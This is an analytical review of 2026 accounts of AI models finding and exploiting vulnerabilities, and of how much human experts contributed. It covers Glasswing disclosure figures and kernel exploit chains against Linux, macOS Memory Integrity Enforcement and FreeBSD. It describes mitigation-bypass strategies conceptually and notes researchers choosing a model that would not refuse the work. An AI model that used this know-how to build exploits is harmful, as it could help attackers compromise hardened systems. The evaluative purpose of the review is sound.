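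In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity asks how the 94.2% figure accounts for more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger. The duplicates are weak evidence against the figure, because a bug that someone else has already reported is still real, although reviewing it again wastes time. The withdrawn findings could matter more, depending on why Anthropic withdrew them. Anthropic cautions that the security firms, not the maintainers, decide what counts as a true positive, and that they can make mistakes. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

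By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called this "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic's explanation was that the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, that its count missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first reason mostly no longer applied to those bugs by November, when Garrity found only 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger may be incomplete, though, since VulnCheck had itself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes listed there.

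### What maintainers received

In May 2026, Mozilla wrote that only a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-generated security reports as "unwanted slop". A plausible but wrong report takes almost no effort to generate and a lot of time to refute. Mozilla attributes the improvement to more capable models and better systems for testing their findings. Firefox shipped around 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

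Few open-source projects could do the same. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Linux kernel maintainers receive similar reports from many sources. Bajaj and colleagues alone found around 200 distinct crashes in the kernel, and were still disclosing them after more than 20 had received CVE numbers.

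The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience than Mozilla. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) states that Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered in the analysis he had published by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were low severity, and 9 still awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck. He had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the 25 he had decided on. This small sample from one project does not refute the 94.2% figure, which covers findings that security firms had reviewed, but it suggests that maintainers may receive more false reports without that review. In October Anthropic launched a service that scans a project on request and leaves the maintainers to triage the results.

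The share of reports that are real affects how much work each real bug takes. Suppose each report takes two hours to check, and each real bug takes another six hours to fix. If *p* is the share of reports that are real, each real bug takes an average of 2/*p* hours of checking plus six hours of fixing.

| Share of reports that are real (invented) | Hours of checking per real bug | Hours per real bug, with the fix | Hours for all 100 reports |
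|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 46 | 230 |
| 50% | 4 | 10 | 500 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 8.2 | 740 |

Raising the share of reports that describe real bugs from 5% to 50% saves 36 hours per real bug, while raising it from 50% to 90% saves less than two more. But going from 5% to 90% more than triples the total workload, because the project has 90 bugs to fix instead of 5, so maintainers can fall further behind even when the reports are much better.

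A good test case helps by making each report quicker to check. If checking took 15 minutes instead of two hours, a project with only 5% true reports would spend five hours per real bug instead of 40. The time per real bug also depends on what counts as real. At two hours a report, checking the Firefox batch would have taken two hours per bug if every crash counts, but about ten hours per security flaw.

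### The judgements left to people

Agents can now confirm most memory errors without help if someone has given them a working copy of the target and a verifier. People do part of this setup. Mozilla went through many rounds of adjustment with its engineers before its system fitted the browser, and for firmware, a person may need to connect physical devices. People also have to make the final decision when a flaw depends on what the software is supposed to do.

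Agents also do much of the explaining, as Opus 4.6 did when it diagnosed the kernel race in several hours. Maintainers still have to decide whether the explanation is complete enough to base a fix on. Anthropic's tools check that a proposed patch stops the original bug and doesn't break the program's tests, but the company does not guarantee that passing patches are fit to merge. An expert can understand one path to a flaw and miss another, as Heelan did in his own fix for the Kerberos bug.

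The models' judgement is least dependable on severity, and there is often no human judgement of exploitability to compare it with. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. It rates a memory error as high severity from the symptoms of the crash, if ordinary browsing can trigger it, and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. The 180 high ratings in Firefox 150 therefore don't establish that those bugs can be exploited. The policy makes sense for a browser maker, which has to fix the bug either way and would rather spend the time finding the next one, but an attacker has to find out whether the bug can be exploited.

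## Teams of experts and models against hardened kernels in 2026

In 2026 two groups of security researchers built exploits from bugs that a model had helped them find, and published some account of who did what. A group at Arizona State University attacked the Linux kernel with Opus 4.6, and Calif, a security firm in Palo Alto, attacked the macOS kernel with Mythos Preview. Both kernels had their usual defences on. Both groups concluded that the model needed an expert, but only the Arizona State researchers explain in any detail what the expert contributed.

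### Two days at one obstacle

The Linux bug, CVE-2026-31419, was in the part of the kernel that makes several network connections behave as one. In one mode, the kernel sends every packet over all the connections. It copies the packet for each connection except the last, sends the original over the last one, and then frees the original's memory. But the code identified the last connection from a list that could change while the code was running. If someone added a connection at the wrong moment, the kernel treated two connections as the last and used the packet again after freeing it.

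The bug was in the kernel from January 2022 until a one-line fix in March 2026, although Google's fuzzer syzkaller tests the kernel continuously. Fuzzers of this type concentrate on inputs that reach new code. Bajaj and colleagues explain that this doesn't guide them to this bug, because two very different pieces of code have to run at almost exactly the same time, and the fuzzer gets no sign of progress until they collide. The agent worked out which functions send packets and which ones change the list of connections, and directed the fuzzer to spend more time on both groups. The crash report didn't reveal the cause or provide a reliable way to repeat the crash, so the agent had to guess that two operations were colliding and write a program to prove it.

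Exploiting the bug was harder. The agent spent two days failing to get past the safety check that kept killing the attacking process. An expert got past it by reading the code and realising that a feature from an unrelated part of the kernel's networking code could change the timing enough to turn the fault into a usable primitive.

The expert contributed broad knowledge of the kernel's other features and the idea of using one of them for a purpose its designers probably never intended. The agent had diagnosed the bug itself, and the other feature's source code is public. But the two parts of the kernel are unrelated, so someone who studies only the faulty code is unlikely to think of combining them. Knowing which features are worth considering also helps in a kernel of more than 30 million lines.

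The agent later tried two techniques that could not work because the kernel stores the data they rely on separately from network packets. The separation seems to be fairly recent for at least one of them, so older descriptions of that technique would have been misleading. The researchers explained how the kernel arranges its memory and told the agent what kind of data to use instead. An up-to-date reference work could probably have provided the same help, but it is harder to imagine one providing the timing idea.

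The agent built most of the rest of the exploit, which runs the attacker's code in the kernel of a modern Linux distribution despite randomised addresses, a hardened memory allocator, and processor features that stop the kernel from running or reading an ordinary program's memory when it shouldn't. Bajaj and colleagues write that the agent completed the remaining steps once it had the primitive. They also write that the expert helped it choose the primitives and the method for the final exploit, and that they had actively guided it through the harder steps. So the human contribution was one decisive idea and several smaller corrections, on top of the collection of techniques the agent started with.

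This is the best-documented case of its kind, but it is still an anecdote. Bajaj and colleagues state that they did not investigate or automate exploit generation, and did not design their workflows to weaponize bugs. They describe an exploit for only one of their kernel crashes, and don't say how many others they tried to exploit or whether the agent ever got past a similar obstacle by itself. Opus 4.6 was stuck for two days, but it might have succeeded given a week or ten fresh attempts.

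The result may also be several months older than the paper, which appeared in October 2026. The bug was fixed in March, so the researchers may well have built the exploit in the spring. By the time they wrote the paper, they had used versions up to Opus 4.8 on Windows drivers. They do not report testing a newer model on the same obstacle, which would have been easy and informative.

Some chains in their paper needed less help. The researchers noticed that an agent with a list of web application vulnerabilities could combine some of them into a powerful end-to-end attack. Flaws in web applications often give an attacker something useful straight away, such as another user's data, so combining them can be mostly a matter of seeing that one leads to the next. In the kernel, the agent had to create the useful capability first, and it got stuck at that step.

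### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

Bajaj and colleagues also used Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in XNU, the kernel that macOS and iOS share. One of the bugs was more than ten years old, and an attacker could trigger it over a network. To prove that the bug was real, the agent had to implement one side of a complex protocol itself, because existing implementations were not flexible enough. The result was a proof of concept, but turning a memory error into an exploit on a Mac with an M5 chip also requires getting past Memory Integrity Enforcement, the tagging system that Apple announced in 2025.

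Under this system, a program can access a piece of memory only through a pointer, or stored address, that carries the matching tag. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* reports that every 16 bytes (128 bits) of memory has a four-bit tag. Four bits out of 128 is about 3%, which matches the article's figure for the system's memory overhead.

The tags can stop a use-after-free as well as overflows like the one in the picture decoder. Once the system has given the freed memory a new tag, the old pointer no longer matches. Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a random guess would be right about one time in 16. But a wrong guess in the kernel normally crashes the whole machine, which makes guessing slow and conspicuous.

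Tagging comes from a 2019 specification by the chip designer Arm, which meant it as a tool for finding memory bugs, according to 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit*. Apple built a permanent defence on it and added others. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) describes the combined defences as a mesh of overlapping filters in the hardware, the kernel, ordinary programs and the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system.

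But a tag only determines whether a pointer may access a piece of memory. It doesn't check whether the program should be using that memory the way it is, so some attacks are still possible with the right bugs.

### Calif's M5 exploit, April and May 2026

Calif's exploit starts from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1 and ends with full control of the machine. It combines two bugs in the code that connects a Mac to file servers. One leaks leftover contents of kernel memory, and the other makes the kernel treat one kind of record as another. Neither is a plain overflow or use-after-free, the errors that memory tagging catches most directly. The exploit is also "data-only", meaning it changes data the kernel relies on without redirecting which code the kernel runs, so defences that guard control flow do little against it.

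In a short history of the work published in May, Calif describes the macOS attack as an accidental discovery. The firm had already been exploring how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tooling, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview "helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout exploit development".

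In this history, Calif names Dang as the finder of the bugs, but a few paragraphs later it says that Mythos discovered them quickly because they belong to known classes. The most likely explanation is that Dang was running the model and checking its output, as Google's analyst may have done with Big Sleep in 2025, but Calif doesn't say so. It also doesn't say who chose which part of macOS to search, or who first saw that the two bugs would work together.

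The division of labour is even less clear for the exploit. Three people and a model worked on it for less than a week, and "assisted throughout" could mean anything from writing most of the code to answering questions. News accounts differ. TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming* describes Calif as using Mythos to link the bugs. iClarified's *Researchers Bypass Advanced macOS Security Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the team built the exploit code in five days using Claude, but still needed significant human expertise.

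Calif says it needed experts because Memory Integrity Enforcement was new and bypassing it autonomously "can be tricky". Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they were of familiar types, and Calif says the model generalises well within a class of problems once it has learned how to attack that class. Thai Duong, Calif's chief executive, made a stronger claim to the Wall Street Journal. Soha's *Apple nghiên cứu hệ thống phòng thủ 'đỉnh cao' mất 5 năm*, a Vietnamese report on the interview, quotes him as saying that Mythos was very good at reproducing documented attacks, but that Calif had never seen it come up with new attack techniques.

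The argument is plausible, partly because Apple's research found that Memory Integrity Enforcement disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, as Calif points out. If that's right, a model that can only reproduce published attacks would have little that works against it, and someone would have to contribute a new idea.

Calif may have been right that Mythos Preview could not have bypassed the defence alone, but its project did not test this. It set out to test "what's possible when the best models are paired with experts", apparently had experts involved from the start, and doesn't describe the model trying and failing. At Arizona State, by contrast, the agent failed for two days before anyone stepped in, which is some evidence that it needed the help. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, reports that an agent using a different model, Kimi K3, tried for five days to rebuild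 the exploit without gaining full control, but this is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. Duong's remark also dates from mid-May, about five weeks after Anthropic gave its partners the model.

Calif contrasts its five days with the five years that Apple spent on the defence, but Apple had to make a whole class of attacks harder, whereas Calif needed one pair of bugs that worked. Blazakis and colleagues consider this pair especially powerful, though not unique. The five days began when Dang found the bugs, so they leave out the firm's earlier work on memory tagging and whatever the team already knew about Apple's kernel.

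Calif delivered a 55-page report to Apple in person and withheld the details until Apple fixed the bugs in macOS 26.6. On 27 July, Blazakis and colleagues described both bugs and invited people, AI systems and mixed teams to exploit them before Calif's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. They promised to publish the full technical report after the talk, but in mid-November it was still missing from Calif's list of its Apple research. The July post doesn't mention Mythos Preview's role, so the few sentences from May remain the most detailed account of who did what.

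### Four hours for two remote exploits, August 2026

Calif's next project took hours instead of days. On 6 August Apple released an emergency macOS update that fixed one flaw, CVE-2026-65400, in Screen Sharing, which lets people use a Mac from another computer. In *Password Fiction*, Esser (2026) reports that Calif compared the program before and after the update and had a working exploit about four hours after starting. The firm did the same for an older Screen Sharing flaw, which Apple had fixed in July without announcing it. Esser gives four hours as the total for both exploits, spread over a weekend. Each exploit lets a stranger on the network take full control of an unpatched Mac with Screen Sharing switched on.

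These exploits were quicker to build than the M5 chain and, unlike it, work remotely, but they did not have to bypass Memory Integrity Enforcement. Both flaws are mistakes in the login procedure. The attacker sends one or two messages and the program lets them in, so they don't need to corrupt memory or find an address. The bugs were also N-days, so Calif could use Apple's update to locate them. The four hours of work are good evidence of how quickly a patch can be turned into an attack, but very little evidence of whether a model can defeat a hardened kernel.

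They say even less about who did the work. Esser writes that "we" built the exploits. He notes that everyone in the story except a researcher known as osxreverser was running a model, but he doesn't name Calif's model or describe what it did. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* attributes both exploits to an AI agent, which may be true, but Esser doesn't claim it.

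In July the company Bynario described a Screen Sharing bug that its automated workflow, which used GPT-5.5, had found. An attacker needed the password to use it. On the same day the researcher osxreverser pointed out publicly that the program had contained a far worse bug, which needed no password and which he had found without a model. He released an obscured demonstration and refused to explain it, but another researcher soon published a full explanation, written with AI. Esser thinks osxreverser's announcement probably also sent people back to the same code, where someone found CVE-2026-65400, a discovery Apple credited to Alfredo Pesoli of Bynario.

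If Esser is right, osxreverser contributed to the second discovery mainly by telling everyone that this program was worth another look. Even that small piece of information is valuable to people with models that can search code quickly. Google's threat analysts gave Big Sleep a similar advantage in 2025 when they passed on traces of an attack.

### Other accounts from 2026

One case on Calif's list of Apple research involves a browser. In April 2026, a Calif researcher used Claude to take apart an existing exploit for Safari on the iPhone and adapt it to his Mac. Claude then wrote its own variant. Because someone else had built the original, the case fits Duong's description of Mythos as good at reproducing and reworking documented attacks.

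In another project, a model found the additional bugs needed for an exploit chain. Tsai (2026), in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*, quotes Esser's summary of the project from the announcement of a forthcoming Black Hat talk. The targets were exclaves, isolated parts of Apple's system that protect sensitive functions such as the light showing that the camera is on. A single bug gave Esser's team a foothold on older devices. An AI agent, working in a research environment that the team had built, then kept finding bugs until the team could run code on the newest devices as well. The researchers combined the bugs to move from one exclave to the next.

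Here the model helped with exploitation because it was good at finding bugs. When a chain stalls at a barrier, another bug is sometimes more useful than a clever technique, and an agent can keep searching for one. Esser's summary is only an advertisement for a talk, and it doesn't specify whether a person or the agent found the first bug, or how much the agent did to combine the others.

Many teams have probably done similar work without publishing it. In *Postcards From Las Vegas*, Plaskett (2026) writes that his group at the security company NCC Group uses agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, sometimes with people involved and sometimes autonomously. He gives no examples but promises more information later.

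### Problems with the evidence

Outsiders have confirmed that the main exploits are real. Google paid for the Linux exploit through kernelCTF, its bounty programme for attacks on the kernel, and Apple fixed both bugs in the M5 chain. Michał Zalewski, a former Google security researcher who took no part in the project, reviewed Calif's work and considered it significant because macOS is so hard to attack, although he thought some of the hype around Mythos might be overblown. But the bounty and patches don't show who had which idea. Readers have to rely on the people who did the work for that, and neither group has published the agent's full record.

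Even an honest team could misjudge how much the person and the agent each contributed. Over several days of back-and-forth, a person may suggest a direction, the agent may make it work, and both contributions may be necessary. People tend to remember the moment when someone got past an obstacle better than the dozens of small corrections before it or the routine work the agent did without trouble. The Arizona State account has exactly one such moment, which is a reason to read it with some caution.

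The published cases are also mostly successes. By late July, Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March, and the M5 chain used two. No one can say how often an expert with a model succeeds without knowing how many of the others the team tried to exploit. Calif sometimes describes unfinished work. In an April post, it described a way out of a virtual machine on a Mac but acknowledged that Apple's sandbox would still confine the attacker, so a full escape would need another bug. Accounts of unfinished work are rare, though they would be at least as informative as another success.

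Nobody in these accounts ran comparisons such as giving the same bug to the expert alone, the model alone and the two together. Experts still build difficult exploits in the traditional way. At DEF CON in August 2026, Plaskett and Robert Herrera presented a reliable attack on the Linux kernel through a USB device, which used one bug to find the kernel's addresses and another to run code. In their summary, they credit a novel technique of their own and mention no model. They also don't say there how long the work took, so there is no way to tell how much time a model would have saved them.

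A person may also step in for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Bajaj and colleagues complain that the safeguards in leading models obstruct legitimate security research, even for researchers the companies have verified, and can unexpectedly stop a task or switch to a different model. They don't say that this happened during the Linux exploit. But when a safeguard interrupts an agent and a person finishes the work, the result looks much as it would if the agent had not known what to do.

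Calif also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It sells security services, and according to Soha its website advertises that it works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find interesting bugs and develop exploits. The company had early access to Mythos Preview. It benefits if customers believe that the models are extremely powerful and that getting the best out of them takes experts. But its statement that Mythos Preview needed help is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic than Anthropic's own claims from a month earlier.

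The Linux case is therefore the main evidence for the idea that people supply one decisive step while the model builds much of the exploit. The M5 chain fits that idea, but it would fit equally well if three very good researchers did most of the difficult work and used the model to go faster.

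## Exploit chains attempted with little or no human help

An expert helped with the Arizona State exploit because the agent had been stuck for two days. In other projects from 2026, people set the goal and left all or nearly all of the technical work to the model. Most of these cases come from Anthropic, which described a series of exploits by Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model.

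### Mythos Preview's browser and Linux chains

The most ambitious exploit in that account attacks a web browser, combining four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues introduce it as written by Mythos Preview, but they also report that staff helped the model extend browser exploits it had begun alone. In one case, the finished exploit let one website read a visitor's data from another, such as their bank's. In a second case, they write that "we chained" the exploit with a sandbox escape and a further flaw, so that opening a web page gave the attacker write access to the kernel.

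The four-bug exploit may be this second case or a different one. If it is the same, people took part in the stage that turned a foothold in the browser into a long chain. Carlini and colleagues don't describe this help, which could have been as little as asking the model to continue or as much as choosing the next bug. The four-bug exploit, their most impressive, is therefore rather poor evidence that the model can build a long chain alone.

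Their claims about Linux are clearer, because they describe the model as working independently throughout. One chain used three new vulnerabilities. The first revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second let the model read an important record, and the third let it write to memory that the kernel had already freed. The model arranged for that memory to hold something useful when it was overwritten, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also found that the kernel deliberately gives programs one of its own addresses, which defeats address randomisation without any memory error.

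Most of these bugs were unpatched or only just patched in April, so Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the same abilities on old ones. They gave the model a list of 100 known memory-corruption bugs in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to build an exploit from each, adding other bugs where needed. More than half of the attempts succeeded, and the researchers published the two they thought best showed the model's abilities.

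In one of the two, Mythos Preview met a safety check that killed the attacking process, as a different check had repeatedly done in the Arizona State exploit. Its first bug let it read kernel memory one byte at a time, but the kernel killed any process that tried to copy from the areas attackers usually want. The model worked out which kinds of memory the check exempts and read only those, which was enough to find the kernel's address and the address of some memory it controlled. Reading alone can't give an attacker control, so it then used a second known bug that made the kernel act on data the model had prepared. The work took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

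So a model got past an obstacle of this type without an expert, though the two obstacles may not have been equally hard. At Arizona State, the agent had almost no time between triggering the bug and being killed, and the solution came from an unrelated part of the kernel. The check that Mythos Preview faced has exceptions that a patient reader can find in the source code.

The bugs had also been public for more than a year. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview some other old Linux bugs, it referred to published exploit walkthroughs. They doubt that such walkthroughs explain the two exploits, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for new bugs. However, outsiders couldn't examine those exploits in April. Both published exploits also need a networking permission that is unavailable on most hardened machines. Carlini and colleagues claim to have several exploits of similar complexity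 that use new bugs and don't need that permission.

### What people still did

| Target | What people supplied | What the model did alone, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Several browsers | The target, and unspecified help in making the exploits more severe | Found the bugs and combined the first primitives |
| Linux, new bugs | The source code, a working copy and a general request | Found the bugs and chained two to four of them |
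| Linux, known bugs | A list of 100 bugs, with the patches that fixed them | Chose the promising ones and built the exploits |
| FreeBSD | The source code, a working copy and a request to include exploits | Found the bug and built the exploit |

People also designed the search. They asked the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started many copies of the model, each on a different file. For software without published source code, they had the model reconstruct the source from the compiled program, then gave it both to examine. These steps included no instructions for exploiting anything, but somebody with no security background might not have thought of them.

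Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If that happened regularly, it would be strong evidence that the model doesn't need an expert. They don't say how often it happened, which programs the engineers chose, or how many engineers got no working exploit. The engineers could presumably also use the search system their security colleagues had built.

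Checking an exploit took less skill than building one. The researchers spent several days verifying and writing up the two Linux examples, and warn that they are not kernel developers and have probably misunderstood some details. They were still very confident that the exploits worked, because they could easily test them by running them, and doing so gave full control of the machine.

Most individual runs fail. In one internal test, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and the model took control of what the program executed on ten targets. Opus 4.6 didn't do so on any. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can afford thousands of runs and will accept any target, but it is less useful to one who needs a way into a particular system.

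### What outsiders could check

Since Anthropic couldn't publish unpatched bugs, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of their reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from it, or write a different document with the same fingerprint. When Anthropic releases a file, readers can check that it existed in April. The hashed files include two browser exploits, several reports and exploits for Linux and FreeBSD, and a way past a smartphone's lock screen.

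The researchers point out that the hashes don't prove what is in the files, which could be empty. Releasing a file would let others test whether the exploit works, but it wouldn't show who wrote which part.

Anthropic promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant by 20 August for anything reported by 7 April. It discussed one Linux chain sooner, in its announcement of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that the chain gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine and that maintainers had already patched the bugs.

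More flaws had become public by 2 November. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed the FreeBSD remote flaw and two Linux use-after-free bugs, described in their titles as letting a local user gain greater privileges. Another FreeBSD finding, with two CVE numbers, combined two faults to do the same. The dashboard also listed a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, that allows improper access to the host's memory. This is probably the virtual machine bug that Mythos Preview failed to exploit in April, although the dashboard doesn't connect the two.

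The dashboard's public list of CVE entries contained none for web browsers, so it does not corroborate the four-bug chain. But the list covers only bugs that Anthropic reported in open-source software through this programme, and browser makers may have fixed the chain's bugs and announced them elsewhere.

The dashboard is also unnecessarily hard to match to the April claims, because the April post used a shorter type of hash and the same file would have a different hash in each. The dashboard's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. However, Anthropic leaves the hash of a withdrawn finding on the list and marks it as withdrawn, so it can't hide a mistake by deleting the entry.

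A CVE entry is decent evidence that a bug was real, but weak evidence that the model chained it with others.

Outside researchers have been able to study more closely how Mythos Preview handles known bugs. Seunghyun Lee, one of the two researchers behind ExploitBench, studied the model's exploit for a 2023 bug in V8. It worked almost every time, while public exploits for that bug depended on luck. In a comment quoted by Cheng and colleagues, Lee recalled privately discussing exactly this approach with the author of an earlier exploit, but they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

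This doesn't necessarily contradict Duong's remark that Mythos hadn't come up with new attack techniques, since at least two people had thought of the plan before the model used it. But if Lee is right that nobody had published the plan, the model had to work it out, and then carried it out even though experts had considered it too much trouble. Anthropic ran the trials, but it gave the transcripts to Lee and his co-author, who verified the results.

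Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. This is outside evidence that the model can sustain work without help, but an attack on a simulated network can succeed without a new exploit chain.

### One FreeBSD bug and two models

The FreeBSD exploit is the clearest case of a model working unaided. Carlini and colleagues call it fully autonomous, meaning that no one took part in finding or exploiting the bug after the first request. Over several hours, the model examined hundreds of kernel files, found the bug and wrote a working exploit.

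The usual defences happened not to apply, but the model still had to solve two problems. The server rejects requests without a valid identifier, and guessing one could take billions of attempts. Mythos Preview found that another part of the server would give a stranger almost everything needed to calculate a valid one. The attack was also about five times too big for the space the bug provided, so the model split it across several requests.

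An independent security company had recently exploited the same bug with Opus 4.6, but only with human guidance, which SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes as substantial. If the older model needed help and the newer one didn't, some of the human work on earlier exploits made up for one model's short-lived limits.

However, the comparison isn't controlled. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor SecureWorld explains what the people told Opus 4.6, or whether it had first failed without their help. A company that wants a working exploit has little reason to withhold a hint that would save a day. The two groups may also have given their models very different tools and amounts of time.

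Bajaj and colleagues object to drawing broad conclusions from autonomous exploits of FreeBSD. They argue that FreeBSD ships without stack canaries or kernel address randomisation by default, so an attacker needs little beyond a working memory-corruption primitive. They contrast this with their own experience on hardened Linux.

They slightly overstate FreeBSD's lack of canaries, since some kernel functions do have them. But the objection is right about this bug, and Anthropic's researchers had practically conceded it in April, when they called the vulnerability and its exploit relatively straightforward. The objection is also consistent with Mythos Preview's failure to exploit Linux over a network.

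The objection does much less damage to the comparison between the models. Opus 4.6 faced the same weak defences and still received help.

Mythos Preview's results on other kernels are a better reply. Its Linux chains had to deal with address randomisation. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported that it had also built chains giving full control of Windows, starting from patches and without access to the source code. Like the Arizona State exploit, these were local attacks, in which the attacker can already run programs on the machine. Together, the Linux and Windows results make it hard to believe that Mythos Preview succeeds only where defences are missing, though Anthropic employees carried out both sets of tests.

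### Help without technical instructions

A security researcher can influence an exploit considerably without explaining how to build it. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes how Claude Opus built an exploit chain from Chrome bugs that Google had already patched. The researcher recognised when the model was stuck, ended hopeless sessions, and steered it towards more promising targets, but taught it nothing about V8 or exploitation techniques. Over 22 sessions, the model tried 27 failed approaches before it found a working chain.

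The researcher compares this to driving a car without touching the engine. The comparison is fair, but knowing where to steer the model is part of the skill. Somebody who already knows how to exploit browser bugs, as this researcher did in at least one case, is likely to notice a dead end sooner than a beginner. The model might eventually have abandoned those sessions itself, at a greater cost, or it might have spent its whole budget on them.

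This makes it hard to draw a strict line between an unaided run and one with an expert. A person who says only "stop" supplies no technical step but does rule out an approach. The same problem affects the best-documented attempt to rebuild Calif's M5 exploit.

### Calif's challenge and Kimi K3

In July 2026, Blazakis and colleagues published a challenge that required entrants to start as an ordinary user and gain full control of a modern Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement fully enabled. Calif asked entrants to continue after they could read and write kernel memory, and to document how they worked. It called the challenge deliberately artificial because the bugs involved might not be the easiest way to take over a Mac, but considered attacks on Apple's kernel one of the hardest and most interesting tests for AI-assisted exploit development.

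Dang, who had found the bugs, publicly suggested that the security researcher Matt Suiche try his agent on the problem. The agent ran on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It worked for 43 active hours, mostly over five days, and used an estimated 8.8 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agent wrote the account of the attempt, which Suiche published on his website with a short note of his own at the end.

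The agent made substantial progress but did not gain full control of the system. It turned the first bug into a small but controlled write to kernel memory, which it confirmed on three restarts. It also found a limited way to read memory through the system's error messages, and worked out the kernel's randomised location on nine restarts. Twice it apparently switched off one of the system's checks on which software may run, judging by how unstable the machine became afterwards.

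The main obstacle was an address that changed every time the machine restarted. Calif's second bug leaks leftover memory, some of which reveals addresses on a busy computer. On the agent's quiet machine, the leak usually returned memory that nothing had used. The agent spent two days studying why and discovered that one of its own tools had been clearing the useful leftovers before it could read them. It also kept searching for a systematic cause, though the outcome was partly chance. After many restarts, it finally accepted that about one restart in 20 might work and built a program to wait for a good one.

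The agent called the remaining work "real but boring" and thought it required no insight that it hadn't already shown. This assessment is too generous, because the agent had found that Apple's defences blocked both direct routes from its primitives to full control, and it had not tested its plans for the final step. Knowing the missing address would have let it try those plans, but they might have failed too.

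The agent also worked under different conditions from Calif. Its target was a virtual machine on an M5 Max computer, whereas the challenge specified a device with full Memory Integrity Enforcement. According to the agent's account, every mitigation was on, but the account lists address randomisation and several other protections without mentioning memory tagging. It also doesn't attribute any of the agent's many crashes and dead ends to a mismatched tag. Tagging may have been off, or on without getting in the way, so the attempt doesn't show whether an agent can get past Apple's newest defence. A lack of tagging would have made the attack easier, although the virtual machine also leaked very little information, which may have made it harder.

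Suiche played a small part. The agent describes him as a reviewer who didn't steer its technical choices, and gives examples of his comments. "Grinding won't help, think harder" is only encouragement, but he also told the agent that one approach was a dead end and that it should look at the crash logs, which became one of its best sources of information about the kernel's memory. The agent may have been using the logs already, but this is the kind of advice an experienced colleague gives, so the run was not quite unaided.

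This failure is hard to compare with Calif's success, although both efforts lasted about five days. Calif had three experts and Mythos Preview, but also had to find the bugs. The agent was given the bugs at the start, but it used a different model and had almost no expert help. The lack of experts, the weaker environment or the model could each explain the result. A run with Mythos Preview and no experts would have been a much better comparison. According to the agent, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have refused the work at the first crash log, which would explain why Suiche chose Kimi K3.

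If people supply the decisive step in these projects, it isn't always the same one, because agents get stuck at different points. At Arizona State, Opus 4.6 couldn't turn its bug into a primitive, but it did most of the remaining work once an expert had done so. Kimi K3 built its primitives and got stuck afterwards.

The agent wrote most of this assessment of itself, and Suiche was recruiting for a team that builds such agents, so the account may flatter the agent. But it is unusually open about wasted effort, including the damage done by the agent's own tool. Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but it doesn't seem to have been published. No other entrant seems to have published a full account either, which leaves this failed attempt as the challenge's main public result.

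### OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it classifies dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reached this level if it could find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it could devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

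The first test requires much more than one unaided exploit. The FreeBSD exploit wouldn't meet it, because it targeted only one system and the relevant defences were absent. Mythos Preview's Linux chains come closer, but they require an account on the machine, so they don't show that the model can build exploits of every severity. The second test is harder to compare with these cases, because it concerns whole attacks and depends on what counts as a new strategy.

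Astra's designation is therefore a much broader claim than Anthropic's claims about individual chains. But it is a company's judgement of its own model, and readers can't tell from the category alone which test the model met or what people did during the evaluations. A full log of one chain against a named, hardened system would be better evidence of whether the model still needed an expert.

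## Controlled tests that start from a known bug

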